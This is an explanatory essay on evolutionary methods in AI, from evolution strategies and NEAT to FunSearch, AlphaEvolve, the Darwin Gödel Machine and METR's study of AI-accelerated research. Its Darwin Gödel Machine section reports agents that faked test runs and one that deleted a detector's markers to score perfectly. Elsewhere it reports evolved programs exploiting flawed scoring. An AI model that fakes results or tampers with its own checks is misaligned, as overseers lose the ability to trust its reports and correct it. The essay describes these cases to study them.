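A fitness test gives one number for a whole network. An experimenter could measure how a small change in each of seven billion weights affects that number by changing one weight at a time, but this would take seven billion tests and one more for comparison. Back-propagation finds all these effects by running the network forwards once and then applying the chain rule of calculus backwards through its layers. Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, estimated that skipping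 the backward pass saves about two thirds of the computation. A forward and a backward pass together therefore take about as much computation as three tests.

An evolution strategy can estimate the slopes from scores alone. The version that Salimans and colleagues ran at OpenAI uses this formula:

estimated slopes = (*F*₁*ε*₁ + *F*₂*ε*₂ + … + *F*ₙ*ε*ₙ) / (*Nσ*)

Each *ε* is a list of random numbers, one for every weight, drawn from a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For each of *N* lists, the program adds *σ* times the list to the weights and measures the score *F* of the altered network. Lists that give higher scores count for more in the sum, so on average the sum points in a direction that raises the score.

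In a large network the sum is very noisy. A random list for *d* weights has a length of about √*d*, and only about one unit of that lies along the slope. The rest is sideways movement that has nothing to do with the score. Averaging *N* lists keeps the uphill part and shrinks the sideways part by √*N*. Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, work out the ratio for an evenly sloping landscape:

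sideways movement / uphill movement ≈ √((*d* − 1)/*N*)

| Weights | Sideways units per uphill unit, 30 tests | Sideways units per uphill unit, 10,000 tests |
|---|---|---|
| 60,000 | 45 | 2.4 |
| 4 million | 365 | 20 |
| 7 billion | 15,000 | 840 |

To move as far uphill as sideways, the program needs about as many tests as there are weights, which is no fewer than it would need if it changed the weights one at a time.

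Back-propagation needs a formula that connects the weights to the score. Predicting the next word of a text provides one, because the text contains the right answer and the error varies smoothly with the probability the network gave that answer. There is no such formula for the final score of a video game, because the game's program determines the score from the network's moves. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem by having the network choose its moves partly at random. Back-propagation then calculates how each weight affects the probability of those moves, and training makes the moves from high-scoring games more likely.

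The game still returns only one number, and the method attributes that number to every move. Salimans and colleagues calculated that the variance of the resulting estimate grows almost in proportion to the number of moves, while the variance of the evolution strategy's estimate doesn't depend on the number of moves. Evolution strategies are therefore most promising on long tasks with few rewards.

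### Evolved networks from 2002 to 2020

In 2002 Kenneth Stanley and Risto Miikkulainen published NEAT, short for NeuroEvolution of Augmenting Topologies, which evolves a network's wiring as well as its weights. It starts with the simplest possible networks, and mutations add units and connections. Each new connection gets a number that offspring inherit, so the program can match the corresponding parts of two parents with different structures. NEAT also divides the population into species of similar networks, which gives a new structure time to improve before it competes with the rest of the population.

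The main test was balancing two poles on a moving cart. In the harder version, where the network received no information about speeds, NEAT needed about 33,000 trials on average, while the best earlier evolutionary method needed about 169,000. Stanley and Miikkulainen also tested NEAT on the easier version with parts of it removed. It needed about 5,600 trials instead of 3,600 without recombination, and failed in four runs out of five when its networks could not grow. The networks had only a few units, so the noise shown in the table above was not yet a problem.

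Salimans and colleagues moved to much larger networks and gave up some data efficiency for speed. Their processors shared the same random seeds, so each could reconstruct every other processor's *ε* and had to send only its score. Teaching a simulated human figure to walk took 11 hours on 18 processor cores and 10 minutes on 1,440. On 51 Atari games, the evolution strategy played a billion frames per game, about three times as many as the gradient-based method A3C. It needed about as much computing as A3C because it skipped the backward pass. It scored higher than A3C on 23 games and lower on 28. Training took an hour per game on 720 processors, compared with a day for A3C.

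Later in 2017 Felipe Such and colleagues at Uber tried an even simpler algorithm on Atari networks with about four million weights. It kept the best 20 of about 1,000 networks and made each new network by adding random noise to a copy of one of those 20, without recombining networks or estimating a gradient. It was competitive with the gradient methods of the time on several of the 13 games they tested. But on a few games, networks with random weights also beat DQN, a standard gradient method. Some Atari games are evidently easy to play fairly well by luck, so the result is weak evidence about harder tasks.

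Other researchers evolved the design of a network and used gradient descent to train its weights. In 2018 Esteban Real and colleagues at Google evolved image classifiers from a population of 100 designs. In each round, the program drew 25 designs at random, mutated the best, trained the new network briefly and removed the oldest design. The line of a design that had scored well by luck would therefore die out unless its descendants also scored well. The search tested 20,000 designs in seven days on 450 graphics processors. An enlarged version of the winner classified 83.9% of ImageNet test images correctly, a record at the time. However, people had fixed the overall plan of the network and the list of permitted operations. A search based on reinforcement learning also found designs about as good, though more slowly.

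AutoML-Zero, which Real, Chen Liang and colleagues published in 2020, evolved the learning rule too. Each candidate was a program with three parts: one to set up its memory, one to make a prediction and one to learn from the right answer. All three started empty, and mutations filled them with instructions from a list of 65 basic mathematical operations. The task was to tell two kinds of small picture apart. Evolution first found simple linear rules, then a two-layer network that learned by gradient descent, and then refinements such as adjusting the size of each step. The best program was right 84.1% of the time, compared with 82.2% for a hand-designed two-layer network.

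This was a much better result for random mutation than Friedberg's. Each program was scored on many pictures, so a partly correct one got partial credit, and a single instruction could multiply whole matrices. The team estimated that acceptable programs could still be as rare as one in 10^12. The search succeeded because each test was tiny. Most of what it found was already in use by the 1980s.

### Fine-tuning language models with 30 candidates

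Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) showed in *Evolution Strategies at Scale* that evolution strategies can work on language models with billions of weights, contrary to what most researchers had assumed, at least for fine-tuning, the further training of a model that has already learned from a large body of text. The team added random noise to every weight of the model to make 30 variants, tested each, and moved the original towards the variants that scored above average.

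Their main task was Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 100, 50, 6 and 3 make 950 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. They compared the evolution strategy with two reinforcement-learning methods, including Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). In GRPO, the model writes several answers to each question, and back-propagation makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely. On a model with seven billion weights, the evolution strategy raised accuracy from 31% to 67%, while the best reinforcement-learning result was 55%. The evolution strategy did better on all seven models they tried.

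Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, used the same evolution strategy but a different implementation of GRPO. GRPO came out ahead in seven of their eight comparisons. The two teams' Countdown results overlap for two models:

| Model | Evolution strategy, Qiu | Best GRPO, Qiu | Evolution strategy, Abdi | GRPO, Abdi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
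| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion weights | 37.3% | 14.8% | 53.0% | 56.4% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion weights | 16.8% | 14.5% | 15.2% | 37.6% |

On the Llama model, the two teams' figures for the evolution strategy nearly agree, but the GRPO figure from Abdi's team is more than twice as high as the one from Qiu and colleagues. The large advantage that Qiu and colleagues reported for the evolution strategy may therefore come partly from a weak GRPO baseline, even though they searched for good GRPO settings for each model.

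Other comparisons from 2026 had closer results. In *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026) found that 300 updates of an evolution strategy beat GRPO on all four of their tasks, by 1.5 to about 5 percentage points. In *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave both methods the same amount of compute. GRPO improved the models more when they had one try at each question, while the evolution strategy did better when one correct answer in 16 or 32 tries was enough. On their seven-billion-weight model, the evolution strategy lowered average single-try accuracy from 60.1% to 59.6%.

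The studies also disagree about whether evolution strategies damage what a model already knows. When Abdi and colleagues used them to train a model on Countdown, its accuracy on a common-sense test fell by about 10% from its best level, while GRPO left it stable. Hoy and colleagues trained a model on four tasks in a row, and its score on a general-knowledge test fell from 77.5% to 73.8%, though it became better at following instructions. Ba and colleagues mostly found no such loss, and blame the earlier result on overfitting to a small training set. This explanation would fit both other studies, which used only 200 training examples per task, but nobody has tested it directly.

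### EGGROLL and populations of a million

A large population is slow to test because every candidate has its own weights. Graphics processors work best when they use one block of weights on many inputs at once. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, solved this with a method called EGGROLL, which builds each random change to a weight matrix *M* from two short lists, *a* and *b*. For an input *x*, the altered layer's output is

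*Mx* + *σ* × (*b* · *x*) × *a*

The processor can calculate *Mx* for all the candidates together, and the extra term takes little computation. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, each candidate needs 8,192 random numbers instead of 16.8 million. EGGROLL made training with large populations about a hundred times faster on models with billions of weights.

Although each change is simple, the sum of many can alter the matrix in any direction. Kaya and Hashemi (2026) calculated in *EGGROLL, Unrolled* that at this size the restriction adds only about 0.1% to the variance of the estimate. On one graphics processor and with the same running time, a small language model reached 35% on Countdown with EGGROLL and 23% with GRPO. EGGROLL could test 1,024 answers at once, while GRPO had room for only 64.

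Sarkar and colleagues also trained a small language model from scratch without gradients. The model computed only with whole numbers, so its score changed in steps and back-propagation had no slope to follow. With a population of 1,048,576, it predicted text with an error of 3.40 bits per character, compared with 3.58 for an ordinary network of similar size trained by gradient descent on the same amount of text per step.

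The evolved model used about 180 times as many processor hours. The comparison also favors the evolved model, because the ordinary network was trained with plain gradient descent rather than the improved versions that developers normally use for language models. Both results are poor by the standards of large models, which achieve less than one bit per character. The experiment shows that evolution can train a language model from scratch, but it takes so much computation that no developer would use it while gradients are available.

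### Why so few candidates can be enough

With 30 candidates and seven billion weights, each step goes about 15,000 units sideways for every unit uphill. The method works only because most sideways movement does a pretrained model no harm. In the analysis by Dailey and colleagues, the expected improvement from one step is roughly

*α* × *g* − *α*² × *C*/(2*N*)

when the scores are accurate and the random changes are small. Here *α* is the step size, *g* is the steepness of the slope, and *C* adds up how sharply the landscape curves downwards in every direction. The number of weights doesn't appear in the formula, so flat directions cost nothing.

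With a step size of 0.01, a slope of 1 and 30 candidates, a step gains 0.01 from the slope. It loses 0.0002 to curvature if the landscape has 100 directions with a curvature of 1 and is flat in all the others. If all seven billion directions curve that much, the step loses about 12,000, and making any progress would take more than 35 million candidates.

Several findings suggest that pretrained models are like the first case. *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta, 2020) showed that adjusting a model along a small number of directions in weight space can work as well as adjusting every weight. *Neural Thickets* (Gan and Isola, 2026) cites a case in which a model learned mathematical reasoning through changes to only 13 parameters. In Hoy and colleagues' experiments, the evolution strategy moved the weights about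 90 to 110 times as far as GRPO did, yet reached similar accuracy. When Ba and colleagues reset most of the smaller changes to zero, the model kept most of its gains.

Dailey and colleagues found that partway through training on small Sudoku puzzles, all 30 variants scored worse than the model they came from, but the model continued to improve. Some variants were worse than others, and those differences still indicated which direction would improve the model. The averaged step was also about 11 times shorter than the random changes, so it avoided most of their harm. Moving only towards the best variant, with the step scaled down in the same way, worked less well. An ordinary genetic algorithm, which replaces parents with their best offspring, would have made the model worse. This kind of evolution strategy is therefore closer to a rough form of gradient descent than to natural selection.

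Researchers still disagree about how small the population can be. Ba and colleagues found that 16 candidates did almost as well as 64 on models with 1.5 and 3 billion weights, but not on one with half a billion. *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) traces some failures of tiny populations to how programs rescale the scores. With two candidates, the usual rescaling treats scores of 51 and 50 the same as scores of 90 and 10. A run that had collapsed recovered when the researchers switched the rescaling off. *Hyper-ES* (2026) describes evolving all the weights directly as ineffective and unstable, and instead searches a small space built from directions already known to reduce the error.

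Small populations are still unsuitable for training from scratch. When Sarkar and colleagues trained their whole-number model with a population of two, it did much worse than with large populations. The fine-tuning results start from a model that got most of its abilities from gradient descent, so they are weak evidence that evolution could produce those abilities itself.

### Should a search write the learning algorithm?

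Even if gradient descent is the better way to set weights, evolution might still be the better way to choose which networks to train and which environments to train them in. Clune (2019), in *AI-GAs*, proposed "AI-generating algorithms", which would produce general AI automatically. They would need to search for network designs, learning algorithms, and environments to learn in. He contrasted this with the "manual" approach, in which researchers invent the parts of an intelligence and put them together. He thought either approach could produce general AI first and that both deserved effort.

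Clune had helped to build an example of the search for environments. POET, the Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer, which Rui Wang, Joel Lehman, Clune and Stanley published in 2019, evolves obstacle courses together with simulated two-legged walkers. It starts with one flat course and one walker, and then repeats three steps:

1. An evolution strategy improves each walker on its own course.
2. Mutations make new courses with wider gaps, higher stumps or rougher ground. POET keeps only those that are neither too easy nor too hard for the current walkers.
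3. Walkers try one another's courses, and a visitor that does better replaces the resident.

A run kept up to 20 courses active and took about ten days on 256 processor cores. It produced walkers that could cross courses on which the same evolution strategy failed when it trained on them directly. The exchanges helped because a walker can learn something on one course that it needs on another. One walker learned to shuffle along flat ground on one knee. Its descendant had to stand up to get over stumps, and when it was moved back to the flat course, it beat the original. Novelty search had shown that the best route to a hard goal may not look like progress, and POET deals with that problem. But people had chosen the walker's body and the kinds of obstacle, so POET could never produce a course that required anything except walking.

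Byrnes (2021), in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, expected researchers to write the learning algorithm by hand. They would thereby do the work of natural selection, which was the outer loop that produced the brain. He thought the machine would then acquire its knowledge by learning within its own lifetime. He pointed out that people, rather than automated searches, had invented all the well-known learning algorithms.

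There have since been exceptions to that record. In 2023 Google researchers evolved programs to find a training rule called Lion, which worked at least as well as the standard rule on many image and language tasks. However, the search started from a rule that people had written, and the researchers simplified the result by hand, so Lion is a better example of evolution improving a learning algorithm than of evolution inventing one.

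The computation an outer loop needs is a stronger reason to side with Byrnes, because testing each candidate takes a whole lifetime of learning. If each candidate needed a training run as large as Grok 4's, all the AI chips in the world in May 2026 could test only about 1,200 candidates a year. Researchers can test small networks instead, as Real's team did, but the design that learns best at that size may not learn best when scaled up.

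So far, developers have built the leading systems mostly in the way Byrnes expected. They publish few details of their newest models, but in the known methods, people design the network and write the training rule, then train the network with a great deal of gradient descent. In January 2026, Abdi and colleagues described the methods for adapting language models after initial training as exclusively gradient-based. No leading developer is known to have evolved a flagship model's weights or its learning algorithm from scratch.

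Two features of these systems fit his picture less well. He expected an AGI to be able to read a book and understand the subject better afterwards, but Abdi and colleagues note that most leading models' weights stop changing once training ends. Language models can also learn a new task from a few examples in their instructions, without changing their weights. Gradient descent produced the procedure they use to do this while training them to predict text, so an automatic search created a learner, as Clune had hoped, but without mutations or a population.

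Clune claimed only that AI-generating algorithms might beat the manual approach. The manual approach's success so far doesn't rule that out, but it shows that researchers could make a lot of progress without automating the outer loop. They have run most of that loop themselves, by training small versions of a design, comparing the results and reasoning about what to change next. Turing expected his experimenter to work the same way.

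## Language models as the source of mutations

Since 2022 researchers have used language models to do much of that reasoning. The model reads a program and its test results and proposes a change, and an automatic test determines whether the change is kept. This is the closest anyone has come to automating Turing's directed mutation. Lenat had to write the knowledge for choosing good changes by hand, whereas a language model learns it from a vast range of human text and code.

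### One cycle on a short program

Suppose the task is to pack items into as few bins as possible. Each bin holds 10 units, and the program has to place each item before it sees the next one. The starting program uses the first bin with enough room:

```
def choose(item, bins):
    for b in bins:
        if b.space >= item:
            return b
    return new_bin()
```

One cycle could then go like this:

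1. **Test.** The evaluator sends the program items of size 4, 7, 3 and 6. The program puts the 4 and the 3 in one bin, the 7 in another and the 6 in a third. It scores three bins, although the items add up to only 20 units and would fit into two.
2. **Prompt.** The controlling software gives the language model the program, its score and the packing, often along with a few other good programs, and asks for an improvement.
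3. **Mutate.** The model notes that the 3 would have filled the bin with the 7 exactly. It rewrites the loop to choose the fullest bin that still has room.
4. **Test again.** The new program puts the 3 with the 7 and the 6 with the 4, so it needs two bins.
5. **Select.** The new program joins the population, and its better score makes it more likely to be a parent in later cycles.

The mutation changes several lines together, and most versions with only some of those changes would not run. Random changes to single letters would almost never produce the whole mutation.

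A program that scores better on one list can score worse on another. With items of size 4, 7, 2, 4 and 3, for example, the old program needs two bins and the new one needs three. A useful evaluator therefore tests every program on many lists. It also has to check that every item ends up in a bin, because otherwise a program that packs nothing would get the best possible score.

### Walking robots and FunSearch

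Lehman, Jain and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the idea in *Evolution through Large Models* (2022). Their language model had learned from programmers' edits to existing code, so its mutations resembled changes a person might make. In one experiment, they planted bugs in a short program that computes the parity of four bits. The random mutations of genetic programming could repair one bug, but their success rate fell exponentially as the number of bugs rose, and they never repaired five at once. The language model's success rate dropped only with the fifth bug. A search with such mutations can cross the flat stretches where Friedberg's search got stuck.

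Lehman's team then evolved Python programs that build walking robots in Sodarace, a simulated two-dimensional world. Their algorithm kept the best robot of each shape and size, not just the best overall, and it produced hundreds of thousands of programs whose robots worked. The model had not been trained on Sodarace, but it had been trained on Python, and people had written the programs the search started from.

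FunSearch, which Bernardino Romera-Paredes and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in December 2023, applied the method to open problems in mathematics. One problem was to choose as many points as possible from a grid with three positions in each dimension, so that no three of them lie on a line. In eight dimensions the grid has 3^8, or 6,561, points. The largest set previously known had 496 points, and FunSearch found one with 512. It evolved a short function that gave each point a priority, rather than the set itself. A fixed program then went through the points in priority order, adding each one that didn't form a line with two already chosen.

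FunSearch also evolved rules for packing bins. On test lists of 100,000 items, the rule from the example above, which chooses the fullest bin with room, used 3.79% more bins than a theoretical minimum. The evolved rule used 0.03% more than that minimum. It puts an item into a nearly full bin only when the fit is very tight, which avoids leaving small gaps that later items are unlikely to fill.

### AlphaEvolve and the 48 multiplications

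Google DeepMind followed FunSearch with AlphaEvolve, which Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, described as a coding agent for scientific and algorithmic discovery. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, compare the two systems:

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| What evolves | one Python function of up to 10 to 20 lines | whole files of up to hundreds of lines, in any language |
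| Time to test a candidate | at most 20 minutes on one processor | can be hours, on many processors |
| Proposals from the model | millions | thousands |
| Stronger language models | no benefit | better results |
| What the model reads | earlier solutions | also background and detailed feedback |

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The standard method takes 64. In 1969 Volker Strassen showed how to multiply 2-by-2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, and applying his method twice to multiply 4-by-4 matrices takes 7 × 7, or 49.

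The new method also works when each entry is itself a block of numbers, so the saving compounds on larger matrices. A 1,024-by-1,024 matrix can be split into a 4-by-4 grid of blocks five times, so the method needs about 10% fewer multiplications than Strassen's, since (48/49)^5 is about 0.90. The record is narrower than some headlines suggested, because mathematicians already had methods that beat Strassen's on enormous matrices, and a method from 1970 needs only 46 multiplications for 4-by-4 matrices of ordinary numbers, though it fails when the entries are blocks.

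AlphaEvolve evolved a program that used gradient descent to search for such methods, and that program found this one. According to Google DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), improving the search program took 15 mutations, which changed such things as the starting values and the measure of error.

Google also used AlphaEvolve to improve its own systems. An evolved rule for assigning jobs to machines recovers on average 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources. An evolved way of dividing up large matrix multiplications made one important routine 23% faster and cut the training time of Gemini, Google's language model, by 1%. Gemini models had proposed the mutations, so they helped speed up the training of their successors. *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) also lists circuit design and compiler output among AlphaEvolve's uses.

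### A trial on 67 mathematical problems

Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and Wagner tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. It matched the best known result on most, improved on several, and failed on some. Setting up a problem usually took a person a few hours at most.

They mostly evolved search programs here too. Each program gets a fixed time, say 100 seconds, to improve on the best construction so far, and is scored on the quality of what it finds. One slow, compute-heavy reply from the language model can therefore lead to millions of trials that each take little compute. Programs that explore broadly tend to do best early in a run, while those that make small refinements do better later. The result often comes from a chain of specialised programs, so it can be hard to explain how the search reached it.

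On one problem in the trial, a hint greatly improved AlphaEvolve's results. The problem asks for the smallest set of points with a certain property in a plane of *q*² points. Without help, AlphaEvolve found sets that left out on the order of *q* log *q* points. Mathematicians knew that about *q*^1.5 could be left out, which is far more when *q* is large. When the team told AlphaEvolve that this was possible, but not how, it quickly found sets that left out a constant multiple of *q*^1.5 and eventually matched the known figure. Georgiev and colleagues also report that experts in a problem always got much better results from AlphaEvolve than other users did.

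They compared an expensive language model with one that cost about a fifteenth as much for input text and a thirtieth as much for output. On one fairly simple problem, the cheap model needed about twice as many calls but still beat the published record for a few dollars. On the harder problem about sets in a plane, it never found the most elaborate constructions. Runs that used only strong models sometimes did worse than runs that included a weaker one, perhaps because the weaker model's odd suggestions kept the population varied. Running more searches in parallel gave results sooner but took more calls in total, just as a larger population in nature saves time without reducing the total work.

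ShinkaEvolve, an open system that the Japanese company Sakana AI released in 2025, cut the number of proposals much further. It discards proposals too similar to existing programs before testing them, and it learns which of several language models gives the most useful changes. Its main demonstration was packing 26 circles of any size into a square to maximize the sum of their radii. It reached a sum of 2.63598 in 150 generations, slightly above AlphaEvolve's 2.63586. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) puts the cost at about $12.

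Part of that efficiency came from the prompt, which contained expert advice such as placing larger circles near the centre. Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve three times with this advice and three times with hardly any. It reached the published result in all three runs with the advice and in one of the other three. The drop from millions of proposals to 150 therefore reflects better models and hints as well as better evolution, and the three systems also worked on different problems.

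In 2026, AlphaEvolve raised the lower limit for the Ramsey number R(3,13) from 60 to 61, and for four other Ramsey numbers by one each, as the Vietnamese newspaper Báo Gia Lai reported in *AlphaEvolve của Google DeepMind vừa phá 5 kỷ lục về số Ramsey*. R(3,13) is the smallest number of guests that guarantees either three who all know one another or 13 who are all strangers. In August, an agent built on Anthropic's Claude beat a 2011 record for packing 27 circles by 0.023%, according to Cognizant's *How a Self-Improving AI Agent Broke a Decade-Old Math Record* (2026). The agent wrote and rewrote its own solver without being given an algorithm.

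### Agents that rewrite their own code

A coding agent is a language model together with ordinary software that lets it open files, run tests and try again. That software is code, so an agent can edit it. In 2003 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the change will help. Such proofs are infeasible for most programs, so the system in *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) tests whether a change helps instead of proving it.

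The system starts with one agent and keeps every working agent it produces in an archive. In each round it picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents that score well and have few offspring. The parent reads a record of a task it failed, chooses what to change, and edits a copy of its own code. The system then gives the new agent a coding test and adds it to the archive if it can still edit programs.

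After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of a set of real software problems, up from 20%. On a separate set of programming exercises in several languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The changes were ones a good engineer might make, such as better file-editing tools, or producing several solutions and choosing among them. Some of the best agent's ancestors scored worse than their parents, much like on the route to EQU in Avida. A version that kept no archive and always built on the latest agent made much less progress.

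One run on the software problems took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, or roughly $275 for each new agent. Every agent used the same language model, so this is evidence that an agent can learn to use a fixed model better, but it doesn't show an agent building a better model.

Some agents also claimed to have run tests when they hadn't, and wrote fake records of the results. The researchers tried to fix this in a run where the score depended on special markers in the agent's log. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers, so the detector had nothing to find. The researchers noticed because they had kept every version of the code and could trace what had changed. This is the same failure as when the program deleted the answer files, except that this agent could read and edit the system that scored it.

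Successors to the Darwin Gödel Machine have changed how the search chooses parents and what it may edit. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) explains that the Huxley-Gödel Machine judges an agent partly by how well its descendants do. Like novelty search, this takes into account that early scores can be misleading. Live-SWE-Agent rewrites its own tools while working on a task. The Darwin Gödel Machine could not edit its rules for choosing parents and managing the archive. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes later systems, including Hyperagents, that can also edit their procedure for making modifications.

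### How much the loop contributes

A language model can write good programs without evolution, so a record-setting result doesn't by itself show that the evolutionary loop helped. Novikov and colleagues tested this by removing parts of AlphaEvolve. When the model always edited the starting program instead of building on improved ones, results got worse on both kinds of problem they tried. This is evidence that the loop helps, though the developers chose the problems.

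Gideoni and colleagues compared ShinkaEvolve with two much simpler methods. One samples many programs independently from the model and keeps the best. The other works in rounds and shows the model a few earlier programs, picked at random from those that ran without error, regardless of their scores. On nine mathematical problems, with $20 for each method on each problem, independent sampling did at least as well as ShinkaEvolve on four, and the method with rounds did so on six. They could afford only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem, so chance may have decided a few of the comparisons. Still, if selection during the search accounted for most of ShinkaEvolve's performance, independent sampling should have done worse, because it selects only at the end.

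*CodeEvolve* (2025) reports that its evolutionary system outperformed ShinkaEvolve and a similar system, OpenEvolve, on six of nine problems at matched budgets. Given the comparison with simple sampling, outperforming ShinkaEvolve is only weak evidence for evolution.

How people set up a problem can matter more than how the computer searches. AlphaEvolve had lowered one mathematical bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521, and ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods reached the same figure. Gideoni and colleagues then rewrote the problem so that the search covered a larger class of functions. With this change, ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods lowered the bound to 0.3482, an improvement about twenty times as large as AlphaEvolve's.

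*LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) examines the cost of each proposal in tokens, the pieces of text that a language model reads and writes and that users pay for. An evolutionary proposal used 16,000 to 39,000 tokens because its prompt contains the current program and several earlier ones, while an independent sample used 4,000 to 6,000. A comparison with equal numbers of proposals therefore gives evolution about six times the token budget of independent sampling.

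The team ran three evolutionary systems 40 times each on five tasks and drew 8,000 independent samples for each task. The table gives the range of evolution's lead over independent sampling across the three systems. For transaction scheduling, the range excludes programs that the team removed because they exploited flaws in the scoring.

| Task | Lead with equal proposals | Lead with equal tokens |
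|---|---|---|
| Heilbronn triangles | 31% to 33% | 23% to 28% |
| Planning data transfers | 2% to 6% | −1% to 5% |
| Circle packing | 2% to 4% | 1% to 4% |
| Transaction scheduling | 3% to 4% | 2% to 4% |
| Scheduling a language-model service | 0% | 0% |

In the Heilbronn problem, the program places points so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. Edits to a good solution keep improving it for a long time. Gideoni's results are consistent with this, since independent sampling scored lowest on this problem, below both methods that built on earlier programs.

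Evolution's smaller leads may still matter, for two reasons. Its scores were still rising when the independent samples ran out, so a longer comparison might have favoured it more. And a lead of 2% would be enormous in a field where an improvement of 0.023% sets a record. Independent sampling is often enough to find a good program on a small budget, but there is more reason to use evolution when the aim is to set a record.

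A comparison from telecommunications is more favourable to the evolutionary loop. *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026), which evolves programs that divide a radio network's capacity, gave each method 64 proposals but did not equalise the tokens used. Prompting alone gained little after its first few tries, while all the evolutionary versions kept improving. At the price ratio that Oved and colleagues measured, an equal budget would have given prompting alone about 365 tries, but it had already levelled off, so the extra tries might not have helped much.

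Even the ranking of evolutionary systems can change with more runs. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution or Illusion?*, found a task on which the system that looked worst after one run was the best after forty. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) reports that about 30% of the lines that evolving programs gained were lines an earlier step had deleted. On mathematical problems, taking one program from the middle of a run and tuning its numerical settings often did as well as finishing the run.

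Gideoni and colleagues also examined the evolution of agents, where each test is noisy. They used several methods to design ways for a language model to answer questions from a mathematics competition. The evolved designs looked good after three evaluations each. After ten, ShinkaEvolve's design was no better than the one from independent sampling, and both were worse than asking the model the same question several times and taking the most common answer. The search had picked designs that scored well by luck.

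Most of this evidence supports Turing's second reason for expecting an experimenter to be quick. Well-chosen changes produce much of the improvement, and repeated selection adds a lot only on some problems.

### What the method needs

The test must be automatic and take little compute, because a run uses it hundreds or thousands of times. It should also give credit for partial success. When Georgiev and colleagues searched for ways to arrange cylinders so that they all touch one another, a score that measured the distances between cylinders gave a faster and more successful search than counting the pairs that touch. A count gives two cylinders that almost touch no more credit than two that are far apart. This is Minsky's mesa problem again, and even clever mutations don't remove it.

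The test must also be hard to exploit. The best program that Oved's systems produced for transaction scheduling scored five times as high as the best independent sample, but it scheduled only three of the 300 transactions. Once the team required every transaction to be scheduled, the lead of the system that had produced it fell to 2%. Selection makes this kind of flaw worse, because a program that exploits it gets the most offspring. In the worst run, the 69 highest-scoring programs all used the same trick. AlphaEvolve also found loopholes in mathematical problems, for example when a test checked only certain points to confirm that a function was positive.

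Writing a good test can be the hard part. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months working out which goals and scores would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. Georgiev and colleagues needed only a few hours for a typical problem, but their problems came from a literature that had already stated them precisely. They found AlphaEvolve best at results that were within reach of existing mathematics and only needed somebody to try enough combinations of standard ideas. They thought it was probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new insight.

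There is still no such test for general intelligence. The Darwin Gödel Machine used coding tasks, on the reasoning that an agent that gets better at coding also gets better at modifying its own code. That is reasonable for one step, but a score on coding tasks doesn't reflect abilities that the tasks don't require.

The other requirement is a mutator with a lot of prior knowledge. *Prior Knowledge or Search?* (2026) tested a language model on problems where most of that knowledge doesn't apply. The model had to look for the best point on abstract mathematical functions of five variables, which don't resemble the code or text it was trained on. CMA-ES, an algorithm that adapts its random steps using only past successes, beat the model on 37 of 48 tasks after 50 tries and on 39 after 100. So the model's advantage as a source of mutations comes largely from what it has learned about programs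 and the subject, and much less from any general skill at searching.

Language models acquired their knowledge through gradient descent on text and code that people wrote. The systems in this section do not change the model's weights, unlike the evolution strategies that adjust weights directly. Their success is poor evidence that blind evolution could create intelligence, because they start with a product of human intelligence. It is much better evidence that evolution goes faster when something intelligent chooses the mutations.

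### Whether evolution is speeding up AI research

If a model can improve programs, it can improve the programs that train models. The nonprofit METR, which evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks in 2026 examining how far this had gone at Anthropic, using internal data and about 15 staff interviews. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

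Part of the estimate comes from a combined score on many benchmarks, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason, and attributed most of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI in research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff who used the strongest internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive on average. A twelvefold gain for individuals alongside a twofold gain for the company suggests that people overestimate how much AI helps them, or that other parts of the work limit the company's speed.

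In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi quotes a passage saying METR learned that the speed-up came mainly from AI assisting researchers rather than working alone. An assistant that proposes a change for a researcher to test does much the same job as the language model in AlphaEvolve. But such assistance need not involve a population of programs or repeated selection among them.

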